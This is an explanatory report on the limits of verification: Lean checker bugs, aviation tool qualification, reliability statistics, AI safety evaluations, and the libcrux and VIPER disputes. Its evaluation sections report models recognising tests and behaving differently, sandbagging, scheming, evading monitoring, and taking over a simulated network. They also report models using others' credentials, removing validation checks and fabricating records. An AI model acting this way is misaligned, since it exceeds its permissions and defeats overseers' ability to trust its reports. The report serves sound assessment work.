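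The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that tests proof checkers on known cases. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers and 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, Nanoda and Lean4Lean rejected all 97, but nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one. Six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof, though two of the six are variants of the same program. A perfect score is reassuring only about mistakes that people already know of, and developers can fix a checker until it passes a published list.

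### Why mathematicians still trust the result

Machine-checked proofs are still valuable despite these bugs, which were all in Lean's implementation, not its underlying logic. The three September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so ordinary work in Lean would not have triggered them. The developers describe them as a concern for people who receive proofs from untrusted sources.

The quick repair is also a good sign, but a safety case should not rely on such speed. A claimed disproof of the Collatz conjecture attracts experts at once because most mathematicians believe the conjecture is true. A proof that a pump's controller has no memory errors would surprise nobody, so a mistake in the proof could go unnoticed for years.

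Using more checkers helps, especially if they differ in kind. Before the Lean and Mathlib organisations certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they ran it through several checkers. According to Mint, these included the official kernel, third-party tools in other programming languages, and two checkers called con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The reviewers also worked from an inert export of the proof, so that no code hidden in the original files could interfere. They declared "full confidence" a day after the release, and there is no good reason to doubt them, since a false proof would have had to pass all of these programs.

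Even the verified checkers have a trusted base. Con-leche is written in Lean and runs on Lean's runtime, so a fault like September's memory error could affect it despite the proof about its source code. Con-ron is written in Rust and does not share that weakness. The Lean manual lists the assumptions that remain even under its strictest procedure: the logic is sound, comparator and the sealed-off environment where it builds the proof both work, no bug affects every checker at once, and the theorem statement means what its readers think it means. The last assumption is the requirement gap again, and adding checkers does not close it.

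### How aviation decides how much to demand of a tool

Few engineering teams can run five checkers on everything. Aviation has a systematic way of deciding where to put the effort. Under DO-178C, developers must *qualify* a tool if they use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means showing that it is dependable enough for its job, and DO-330, a companion document from 2011, explains how. The requirements depend on how critical the aircraft software is and on what an error in the tool could let through.

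DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where the effect would be minor. It combines these grades with three kinds of tool error to give a tool qualification level (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest:

| What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a fault into the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
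| Miss a fault, when developers also use the result to justify skipping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss a fault in the one step that the tool automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that generates flight-control code belongs in the top row, and qualifying it at TQL-1 takes about as much rigour as developing level A software. At TQL-5, the developers write down what they need the tool to do and show that it does this in the setting where they use it. They don't need to know how the vendor built it. Developers seldom qualify their compilers, because they test the compiled program anyway and may catch the compiler's mistakes that way.

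DO-330 does not cover infusion pumps, but the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose the pump's developers use the model checker in place of a manual review for memory errors. If the tool misses an error, the other safeguards remain, so the bottom row applies. Now suppose they also cite the proof as a reason to remove the code that stops the pump when something writes outside its assigned memory. The tool's result is the same, but much more depends on it, so the middle row applies. If a safety case names the tool and its result but not what the developers left out because of that result, readers cannot tell which row applies.

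The scheme is weak where AI models produce the input, because its categories depend on what a tool could miss and not on whether anything is trying to get past it. Tests of a proof checker in normal use would probably not have found the Collatz bug, because normal use goes through the front end. A team that accepts proofs from an AI model would have to add its own hostile tests, like those OpenAI ran on Lean.

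### Language models that review each other's work

Many checks do not use a proof kernel. A language model may review code, write the tests or grade another model's answers, and it often comes from the same family as the model that did the original work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) examines what happens when language models build software, defend it and look for its flaws.

He does not dispute that the models are useful. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and 18 real, previously unknown ones. But he worries that a builder and a reviewer of the same origin may fail in the same places.

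For one kind of flaw, let b(x) be the probability that the builder introduces it in situation x, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer then misses it. If the two act independently within each situation, the probability that a flaw gets past both, averaged over the situations that arise in real use, is

P(escape) = E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E stands for an average. The first term is the builder's average error rate times the reviewer's average miss rate, which is what people usually mean when they call two checks independent. The covariance is positive when situations that are hard for the builder also tend to be hard for the reviewer.

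Eckhardt and Lee developed this model of coincident failures for programs written by separate human teams. Knight and Leveson then tested 27 independently written programs and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Ghanem argues that a shared origin makes the problem worse for language models. A language model that tends to write a certain flawed pattern does so because it treats the pattern as normal, so it will also tend not to flag it in review.

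A developer and a reviewer from separate organisations can still rely on models with the same flaws. IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, defines an independent reviewer as one with technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same model. Even different vendors usually train their models on much of the same public code.

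Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence for each pair of builder and reviewer. An evaluator plants flaws from an unrelated source and compares the reviewer's miss rate on those with its miss rate on the builder's own flaws. In a made-up example, the reviewer misses 5% of the planted flaws and 20% of the builder's, so the ratio is 4, whereas independence would give a ratio of 1. The reviewer is still well worth having because it catches 80% of the builder's flaws, but entering 5% in the safety case would understate how many of those flaws it misses.

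The existing evidence suggests that models share blind spots, but it covers only parts of the claim. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same errors. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so better models may not solve the problem. Two groups repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in 2026, and both found substantial common failures. Nobody has yet measured the effect across building, defending and testing together, and Ghanem calls that part a hypothesis.

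Panickssery and colleagues found that language models also recognise and favour their own output when they act as judges. Comparing a grader's marks with human marks can reveal this bias if the sample includes answers from the grader's own model family. A model trained against a fixed grader may also learn to exploit it, much as the Collatz disproof exploited two checkers.

The best remedy is a different kind of reviewer, such as a static analyser or a proof kernel. These tools have not learned from the same code as the language model, so they do not rely on the same learned patterns of what normal code looks like. Ghanem accepts that they can restore independence, but only for the classes of fault they cover. They cannot determine whether the specification describes the right behaviour. He leaves that judgement to people, along with accountability and the authority to halt the system.

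### Language models as reviewers of safety arguments

A safety case is mostly prose and diagrams, so a proof kernel can check only the part that someone has formalised. Reviewers need help with the rest. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Human reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may end up commenting mainly on its presentation.

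Yu and colleagues turned established criteria for reviewing assurance cases into formal rules and built prompts from the rules. They then asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review several healthcare, automotive and computing cases written in Goal Structuring Notation. They rated the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and sorted the strengths and problems they found into topics.

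Most of the four models did relatively well, with DeepSeek-R1 first and GPT-4.1 second. But they sometimes invented problems or wrote comments too general to act on. Yu and colleagues concluded that the models could assist human reviewers but not replace them. All four are far behind the models of late 2026, so these weaknesses may well have shrunk.

A more lasting limitation is that the study measured whether reviews were coherent, useful and informative, and a review can be all three and still miss a serious flaw. To rely on a model's approval, a regulator would need to know what share of serious flaws the model finds. Ghanem's method of planting flaws in code would also work for arguments. For example, an evaluator could delete the stuck key from the pump's list of overdose causes and check whether the reviewing model flags the omission.

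The result would also depend on who wrote the list. If the pump's makers had a language model draft it and the model overlooked the stuck key, a second model with similar training might overlook it too and rate the list complete. Comparing the list with FDA's published hazards or with reports from pumps in use would add information from outside both models. A human assessor can also add outside knowledge, but Ghanem warns that people who read the machine's verdict before forming their own are no longer independent of it. Assessors who want to consult a model should therefore write down their own doubts first.

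## What do automated tests and AI model evaluations show when they find no failure?

The infusion pump's controller passed 10,000 test demands in a row. If those demands resemble real use, the developers can calculate how often the controller might still fail, but no number of passed tests can show that it never fails.

### How much reliability a clean run supports

Engineers express the reliability of such a system as a *probability of failure on demand* (pfd), the chance that it fails when it has to act. Call the controller's pfd p. If the demands are independent of each other, the controller passes each one with probability 1 − p, and the probability that it passes n in a row is

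(1 − p)ⁿ

A controller with a high pfd could produce a long clean run only by luck. To limit how much luck they will allow for, statisticians find the value of p at which a clean run would have a chance of just 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n. Any higher p would make the clean run even less likely, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the pfd. For the pump, 10,000 passes give a bound of 3 in 10,000.

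A stricter assessor might allow only a 1% chance of such luck. The 3 then becomes 4.6, because e^(−4.6) is about 0.01. Turned around, the formula gives the number of passes that a target requires:

| Target pfd | Passes needed at 95% | Passes needed at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,600,000 |

The pump's makers have run a third of the tests they would need to claim a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and less than a quarter of those they would need for 99% confidence.

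The 95% means that if the true pfd were above 3 in 10,000, a run of this length would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the pfd has a 95% probability of being below 3 in 10,000, because that probability also depends on what the assessor believed before the tests. An assessor who initially treated every value of the pfd as equally likely would put the probability close to 95%, but one with good reason to distrust the developers would not.

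A bound of 3 wrong responses in 10,000 demands can still allow frequent errors in use. If a hospital has 200 pumps and each receives 50 demands a day, its pumps receive 10,000 demands a day, as many as the whole test campaign. The bound therefore allows an average of three wrong responses a day in that hospital. Many of those might be harmless, but the test result falls far short of showing that the controller does not command an overdose.

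### The conditions behind the bound

The calculation assumes that the testers drew the demands independently from the mix that occurs in real use. If they ran the same 100 demands 100 times each, and the controller always responds to the same demand in the same way, the repeats add no evidence, so n is 100 and the bound is 3 in 100.

Leaving out a rare situation can do as much damage. Suppose a key sticks in one real demand in 1,000 and no test includes a stuck key. The tests then give no information about those demands, and the controller could fail on all of them. Its overall pfd could be as high as 1.3 in 1,000, and more tests without a stuck key can't bring the bound below 1 in 1,000.

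The bound also holds only if the test oracle detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. The tests cannot bound the rate of failures caused by an error that the oracle shares with the controller, such as the misplaced decimal point.

Finally, the system must stay the same. When developers repair a fault after a failed test, the repaired controller is a new program with no test history, so strictly speaking the count of passed tests goes back to zero. Developers often argue that the earlier passes remain relevant after a small repair. They may be right, but their argument depends on the code and gets no support from the test statistics.

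### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For a system that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours rather than demands, and the upper bound on the failure rate after t hours without a failure is 3/t per hour. Supporting a rate of at most one failure in a billion hours with 95% confidence therefore takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With a thousand copies running in parallel, the test would take about 342 years.

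Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered the obvious workaround of having separate teams write several versions of the software and choosing the output by vote. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, joint failures would be extremely rare. But Knight and Leveson's experiment had already undermined the assumption of independence, and Butler and Finelli pointed out that no feasible experiment could establish independence at the level required.

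Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion from the assessor's beliefs in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Take an assessor who has no strong opinion in advance and then watches a system run for t hours without failure. For that assessor, the probability that the system will run for another s hours without failure is roughly

t / (t + s)

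When s equals t, this is one half, so after a thousand hours without failure, the chance of surviving the next thousand is only even. The chance of surviving a billion more is about one in a million. An assessor who finishes a short test campaign believing in a very low failure rate must have believed in it at the start, so the belief rests on something other than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini considered other possible grounds for it, including good development practice, experience with similar products and formal proof, and doubted that any of them could justify a failure rate that low.

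Both papers describe a limit on what anyone can demonstrate before a system goes into service. Neither shows that software can't be this reliable, and some of it may be. The limit also applies at failure rates much higher than one in a billion. An AI model that holds 100 million conversations a day and behaves dangerously in one per million would have 100 dangerous conversations a day. To rule out a higher rate, evaluators would need 3 million test conversations, drawn as in real use, with no dangerous behavior.

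### Prompts are not a sample of use

Such a sample is hard to get for an AI model. The pump's makers can record which keys nurses press, but people use a general-purpose model for nearly anything, and its users and tasks keep changing. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot put a model into every possible environment and has to rely on proxies.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, gives recommendations based on the company's experience of building such tests. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not of its capabilities. Many safety tests consist of single prompts, but people who want harmful information often escalate gradually. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that a model that handles the first message well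 "may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals that the user is looking for vulnerable people to target. A test that posed each question separately could correctly record a pass every time without checking whether the model recognises the scam.

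In calculating the bound, each conversation counts as one demand, however many messages it contains. Ten thousand acceptable replies to opening messages limit how often the model fails on opening messages of that kind, but they set no definite limit for the fifth message in a conversation. Anthropic recommends having a second model play the user and respond to what the tested model says, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

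The meaning of a test score also depends on what the test counts. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, but it would be no use to people who need help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals alongside harmful compliance. It also notes that scores can change with the order of the answer options or a switch from multiple-choice to open questions. A score therefore should not be treated as a fixed property of the model, in the way that a probability of failure on demand (pfd) is supposed to be a property of a controller in a given use.

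Anthropic's post gives advice but does not measure how much single prompts miss. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. Petrova and Burden wrote 904 scenarios in six categories, including honesty, corrigibility (whether a model accepts correction) and scheming (whether it covertly pursues its own aims). The scenarios include conflicting instructions, simulated tools and a user who pushes harder over several turns. Human raters checked that the scenarios were realistic, and language models validated against human annotations graded the answers. Even the best of the 24 leading models tested had gaps in particular categories.

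These scenarios are more demanding than single prompts, but they aren't a sample of real use either. The raters confirmed that the situations could plausibly happen, but not how often they do. An average category also has only about 150 scenarios, so even if they had been drawn at random from real use, a perfect score wouldn't support a claim that the failure rate is below 2%.

OpenAI brings its tests closer to real use by taking past conversations, removing identifying details and having different models continue from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses. This is probably the best available approximation to the statistician's ideal. However, the conversations still reflect what people asked earlier models to do, and OpenAI acknowledges that rare failures may appear only after prolonged observation.

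### When the model recognises the test

A pump controller behaves the same way in a laboratory and on a ward if it receives the same inputs. Ordinary software can behave differently when tested, though. The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did so until 2015 because engineers had programmed it to detect emissions tests. AI models often detect tests without anyone having intended it. Their reasoning may include a statement that the situation looks like a test and a guess about what the evaluators want.

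Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, measured what difference this makes. They work at OpenAI and looked at agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, at the moment when an agent comes across a warning. They compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test with how often the same models did so in comparable situations from real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the real cases came from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and gives the main figures:

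| | Safety test | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which the model wrote that it was being tested | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% |
| Rate of respecting warnings | 10.2 to 37.4 points lower | higher for all six models |

These models did worse when they thought someone was watching, although most people would expect them to do better. Hsu and Arnesen favour the explanation that some of them misread the purpose of the test. A model that thinks it is being tested on resisting prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions planted in the material an agent reads, may mistake a genuine warning for a planted instruction and ignore it. Models that guessed this purpose succeeded in 22.8% of attempts, compared with 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings.

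A model's guesses about the purpose of a test could correlate with its behaviour without affecting it, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the model. Telling it only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect one lowered it. This is good evidence that what the model believes the test is for affects its behaviour, at least on this test. The comparison with real use is weaker, because the test cases only approximately match real cases and there were only six models.

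In this study, the test scores would have made the models look worse than they were. The same mechanism could make models look better on a test whose purpose is easy to guess and whose right answer is obvious, so a safety case can't rely on tests to overstate the risk. Developers would have to measure the gap between test results and real use for each kind of test, and they can do that only for behaviour that is common enough and safe enough to observe in real use.

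Counting the cases in which a model writes about being tested may also miss some cases of recognition, because a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among its limitations. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested recognition directly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in the role of research assistant at a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They separately examined whether the models could tell such tests from real deployment, and whether they tended to do so. A finding of no sabotage is much stronger evidence if the model cannot tell the difference.

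More realistic tests help for a while. According to OpenAI, more capable models are better at spotting synthetic data, inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem deliberately placed, so a test environment realistic enough for one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next. Safety precautions can also make tests less realistic. After incidents in its own testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. This was sensible, but a model that will have internet access in use then either takes those tests without it or does not take them.

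### When the evaluators do not try hard enough

Some evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous. Failing the task is the reassuring result, but it has at least three possible explanations. The model may lack the ability. The evaluators may not have given it the tools, instructions or time it needed to show the ability (*under-elicitation*). Or the model may have held back on purpose (*sandbagging*). Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, notes that a model could do this to improve its chances of deployment, to reduce monitoring of it, or because a person told it to.

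Small changes to the set-up can have large effects. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which one change to the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions, moved the rate of scheming from 0% to 59%. An evaluator who had tried only the first configuration would have reported no scheming, and running it a thousand more times would have made that result look firmer without testing the second configuration. The experiment measured what models tend to do, but the same problem applies to tests of what they are able to do.

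In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reports that Anthropic tested whether that model could time harmful actions strategically, but elicited the ability so poorly that the company lost confidence in the result and had no other test to rely on. He advises assuming that future models have the ability. In a critique from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, the writer agrees that the later Claude Mythos Preview posed a low overall risk, but largely because of his prior beliefs. He considers the experimental evidence that the model could not evade monitoring fairly weak, because the model plausibly recognised many of the relevant tests and the evaluators had not brought out its full abilities. This matters because the model's presumed inability to evade monitoring is arguably the most important part of the case for its safety.

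An evaluation can find no failure because it gives the model too little time, which is the simplest form of effort. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, in which it gave AI models the goal of taking administrative control of a protected part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* gives its fastest time as 5 hours and 18 minutes. Had AISI stopped each run after five hours, it would have recorded no successes in 12 runs, which gives a 95% upper bound of 22% on the success rate. That bound would have been valid for five-hour runs, even though the model succeeded in all 12 when allowed to continue.

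Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A one-day limit would therefore have cut off at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs. AISI regards even the actual results as a minimum, since better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human partner could improve on them.

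### How quickly a negative result expires

AISI also ran an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same network. As AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports, that model did not succeed in any attempt:

| Model | Result on Zero Energy | 95% bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No success in any attempt | Depends on the number of attempts |
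| GPT-6 Astra | 11 successes in 11 completed runs | At least 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 successes in 12 runs | At least 78% |

The bounds in the table come from the same formula as the pump's, with successes in place of passes. The run counts are from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Mathur also reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra.

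Suppose a company had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already in use in July 2026, on a similar network that summer and concluded that the AI models then available could not break in unaided. The measured claim about GPT-5.6 Sol would still be true in December, but the useful claim, that AI models cannot break into such a network, would have become false within months, and the company's own records would not show this.

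AISI did not expect this either. It had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its designers did not plant a route in.

The positive results also have limits, which AISI discloses. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, unlike the public versions. No defenders were watching the network or responding to the attack. One important protection was off for technical reasons, and a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The network was also smaller and tidier than most real ones. Britain's National Cyber Security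 Centre, which helped review the network's design, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

The same agency still advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, because it expects models with similar abilities to become available for anyone to download during 2027. The advice seems right, and the reasoning applies beyond networks. *Declare and Justify* (2024), an early argument for making evaluators' assumptions explicit, distinguishes models that evaluators can test from future models, whose abilities they can only infer. If an argument depends on what attackers' models can't do, the relevant models include ones that don't exist yet.

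New tools can have the same effect even if the model stays the same. If a developer gives a tested model access to email, or someone writes better scaffolding for it, the earlier results no longer describe the system in use. Unlike the pump's developers, who know when they have changed their controller, a model's developer may not know about scaffolding that others write.

### What a failure or a pass supports

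When an evaluation finds a failure, that is firm evidence that the model can fail in that way, however many other runs are clean. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to look for misbehaviour, and lets them change the task and try again based on how the model responds. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed validation checks that were in the way, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. Each finding gives engineers a specific problem to fix and to test for afterwards.

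It is much harder to say how often a failure will occur. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog urges caution about the frequencies that such searches produce, because the searches target interesting failures and tailor the details to particular models. How serious a finding is depends on whether a similar situation could arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. In the study of warnings, for example, all six models did worse in the test than outside it. A high failure rate in a targeted search is therefore not an estimate of the pfd, and neither is a clean score on a list of prompts.

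Evaluations can also be useful for comparing models when their scores are inaccurate. In OpenAI's study, models that scored better on the test tended to do better in real use, even though every score was too low. A developer could reasonably use such a test to notice that a new version respects warnings less often than the last one. This result is tentative because it comes from only six models, and it would not justify quoting a score as the rate in real use.

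*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests two questions to ask when a test finds no failure: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? Batalis learned to ask these questions of biology papers, and they match the distinction between a measured claim and a useful one. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts on Zero Energy measured whether one model, with the tools and time that AISI gave it, could take over one network. The results support the claim that this model would probably struggle with similar networks under similar conditions. They are weak evidence about the same model with better tools, and almost no evidence about its successors.

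A pass is also stronger evidence when someone has tried harder to produce a failure. If OpenAI's auditors search for weeks and find nothing, that is more reassuring than a clean score on a fixed list of prompts that the model's developers have used many times. But the auditors choose each attempt based on the last one, so their attempts are neither independent nor a sample of real use. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts therefore does not give a bound on how often the model fails in service.

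## How do overstated verification claims weaken approval?

If a description of verified software covers more than the checks did, people who rely on it to approve a system or choose a component may trust code that nobody verified. The best-documented recent case concerns software that encrypts messages.

### The libcrux dispute

The firm Cryspen develops libcrux, an open-source cryptographic library, and the messaging app Signal uses part of it. Cryspen promoted the library as software that "has been formally verified" and offers "the highest level of assurance". On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) contrasted those claims with a list of vulnerabilities. Nadim Kobeissi, who runs Symbolic Software, later found more. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs.

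Nine of the thirteen bugs were in code that no proof covered. One confused the byte orders that different versions of the code use for numbers, which caused real decryption failures in Signal's protocol. In another, a message counter in hpke-rs returned to zero after about four billion messages. The library then reused numbers that must never repeat, which can let an attacker read or forge messages.

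The other four were in the formal specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) explains three of them, all in ML-KEM. ML-KEM is a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key, and it is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

The simplest is a rounding error. ML-KEM saves space by compressing numbers between 0 and 3,328 into fewer bits and later expanding them again. To round a division by N to the nearest whole number, a program adds N/2 before it divides. Compression divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. Expansion of a d-bit value divides by 2ᵈ, so it should add half of that, but the specification had 1,664 here too. For one-bit values, the specification turned 0 into 832 and 1 into 2,496, where the standard requires 0 and 1,665. (Symbolic Software's statement that the specification was wrong for every input is itself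 a little too strong. For 11-bit values, the two formulas agree on more than two-thirds of inputs, including zero.)

In another place, the specification left out a conversion step and added two quantities in different representations, like adding feet to metres. The third mistake was a supporting statement in a proof. It limited the values a function extracts to one bit, although they are 12-bit values, which go up to 4,095.

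In the first two cases the program was right and the specification was wrong. Trying to complete the proofs would have exposed the mistake, because the code did not match the specification and the proofs would have failed. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that even complete proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong definition. A sound checker would also have rejected the false statement about 12-bit values.

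Nobody noticed because the build instructions made the proof tool accept the relevant files without checking them. Developers call this "admitting" a proof, and do it when a proof is unfinished or takes too long to run. In libcrux, the default setting admitted all the slow modules, and Symbolic Software found no automated run that changed it. Yet the project's status table had a "yes" for correctness beside the modules in question.

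According to the flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which strongly favours Kobeissi, proofs were actually checked for 58.4% of deployed ML-KEM code and for none of the version that runs on the Arm processors in phones.

### The developer's answer

On 12 February 2026, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, published a response, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, which gives a good account of what his proofs leave out. His main example is HACL*, an older library that he helped to write and that libcrux partly reuses. Its developers generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source code, but the library also depends on 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years of use, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unverified C. Users also have to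 trust the proof tool, the compilers and any system libraries.

He wrote that libcrux was still in pre-release and that some of its code was not yet verified. He acknowledged two recent bugs, both in unverified code, and said that nobody had found any in the verified code so far. Symbolic Software published its three findings the same day.

Cryspen could reply that these were mistakes in specifications and proofs, and that the program itself was correct. If, as it could also argue, modules with admitted proofs do not count as verified, then the status table was wrong, and so was Bhargavan's statement that all the code must be reverified before developers merge any proposed change.

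Other documents from the company were more careful than its marketing. The package description, Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), listed the formally verified parts. The list left out the version for Arm processors, but it included serialization, where the false statement was. In conference slides, Cryspen (2025) reported that verification had exposed a timing vulnerability, KyberSlash, which was also present in other widely used libraries. It also warned that the timing check does not catch leaks introduced by a compiler. A buyer would have had a fairly accurate picture only after reading these documents as well as the marketing.

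Kobeissi has a commercial interest in the dispute, because his firm, Symbolic Software, sells security services and has since released hpke-ng, a direct competitor to hpke-rs. Symbolic Software complained that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and then adopted them. According to flyingpenguin, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda thought Kobeissi's conduct looked increasingly like harassment of open-source maintainers, but that the counter bug seemed to be a valid security issue. Cryspen later published its own warnings with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed, and Bhargavan conceded that the company had not handled the warnings well.

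Kobeissi's interest is a reason to be wary of his claims about motives. It matters less for the technical findings, because the code is public and anyone can repeat the arithmetic.

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. He thinks Amazon manages them better because it documents the boundary of its proofs systematically, runs the proofs automatically whenever the code changes, and communicates their scope clearly. In *AWS-LC deploying formally verified PQ crypto at scale*, Kostic (2026) gives Amazon's own account of what each tool shows. Amazon uses the bounded model checker CBMC to check the C code for memory safety and, in some cases, for correct results. It uses the proof assistant HOL Light to show that the handwritten assembly produces correct results. People tend to drop qualifiers like "in some cases"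 when they shorten a description.

### VIPER, the chip sold as proved

A similar argument broke out in the late 1980s over VIPER, a deliberately simple microprocessor. Researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed it for uses such as aircraft and nuclear power stations. *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991) describes it as the first microprocessor sold with a claim that its design was proven. In April 1988, a defence minister told Parliament that he expected to see VIPER in critical defence equipment from the early 1990s (Hansard, 1988).

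Avra Cohn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, carried out the formal proofs under contract. The designers had described the chip at several levels of detail, and the plan was to prove that each description agreed with the more abstract ones. Cohn, in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, sets out how far the work had got:

| Description of the chip | What it covers | State of the proof |
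|---|---|---|
| Top level | The effect of each instruction on memory and the main registers | Serves as the requirement |
| Major states | The sequence of events that carries out each instruction | Cohn proved that it matches the top level |
| Block model | The arithmetic unit, the decoder, the memory and the links between them | Cohn derived its behaviour but did not finish the comparison with the top level |
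| Gates | The circuit design | No formal proof |

The one finished proof established less than it might seem to. Both descriptions of the VIPER chip used the same expression for the arithmetic unit, and the proof never had to evaluate it, so the proof would have succeeded even if the chip could not add. The top-level description also omitted what happens when an operator resets the chip, so no proof against that description could show that resetting works.

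Cohn found small errors in the top two descriptions, but none appeared in the finished chips. She did not count this in the proof's favor, because the manufacturers had apparently worked from different design documents and the first chips were already in production when her work began. If errors in the descriptions did not reach the chips, proving the descriptions correct gave little assurance about the chips.

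The sales material omitted this detail. A brochure from Charter Technologies, a company that sold VIPER products, promised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Cohn found the same claim on the registration form for a VIPER symposium at RSRE. Another company's article went further, stating that the design had been proved down to the gates. Cohn wrote that this claim could be called false, depending on what one means by "proven".

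That qualification matters because people disagreed about what "proof" meant. Clive Pygott, one of VIPER's designers, had checked the gate-level design with a form of simulation, and his report on the method had "Formal Proof" in its title. Cohn considered a proof to be a complete chain of logical steps, and she wrote that RSRE's designers had understood verification in the same way. MacKenzie sees the whole controversy as a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of proof.

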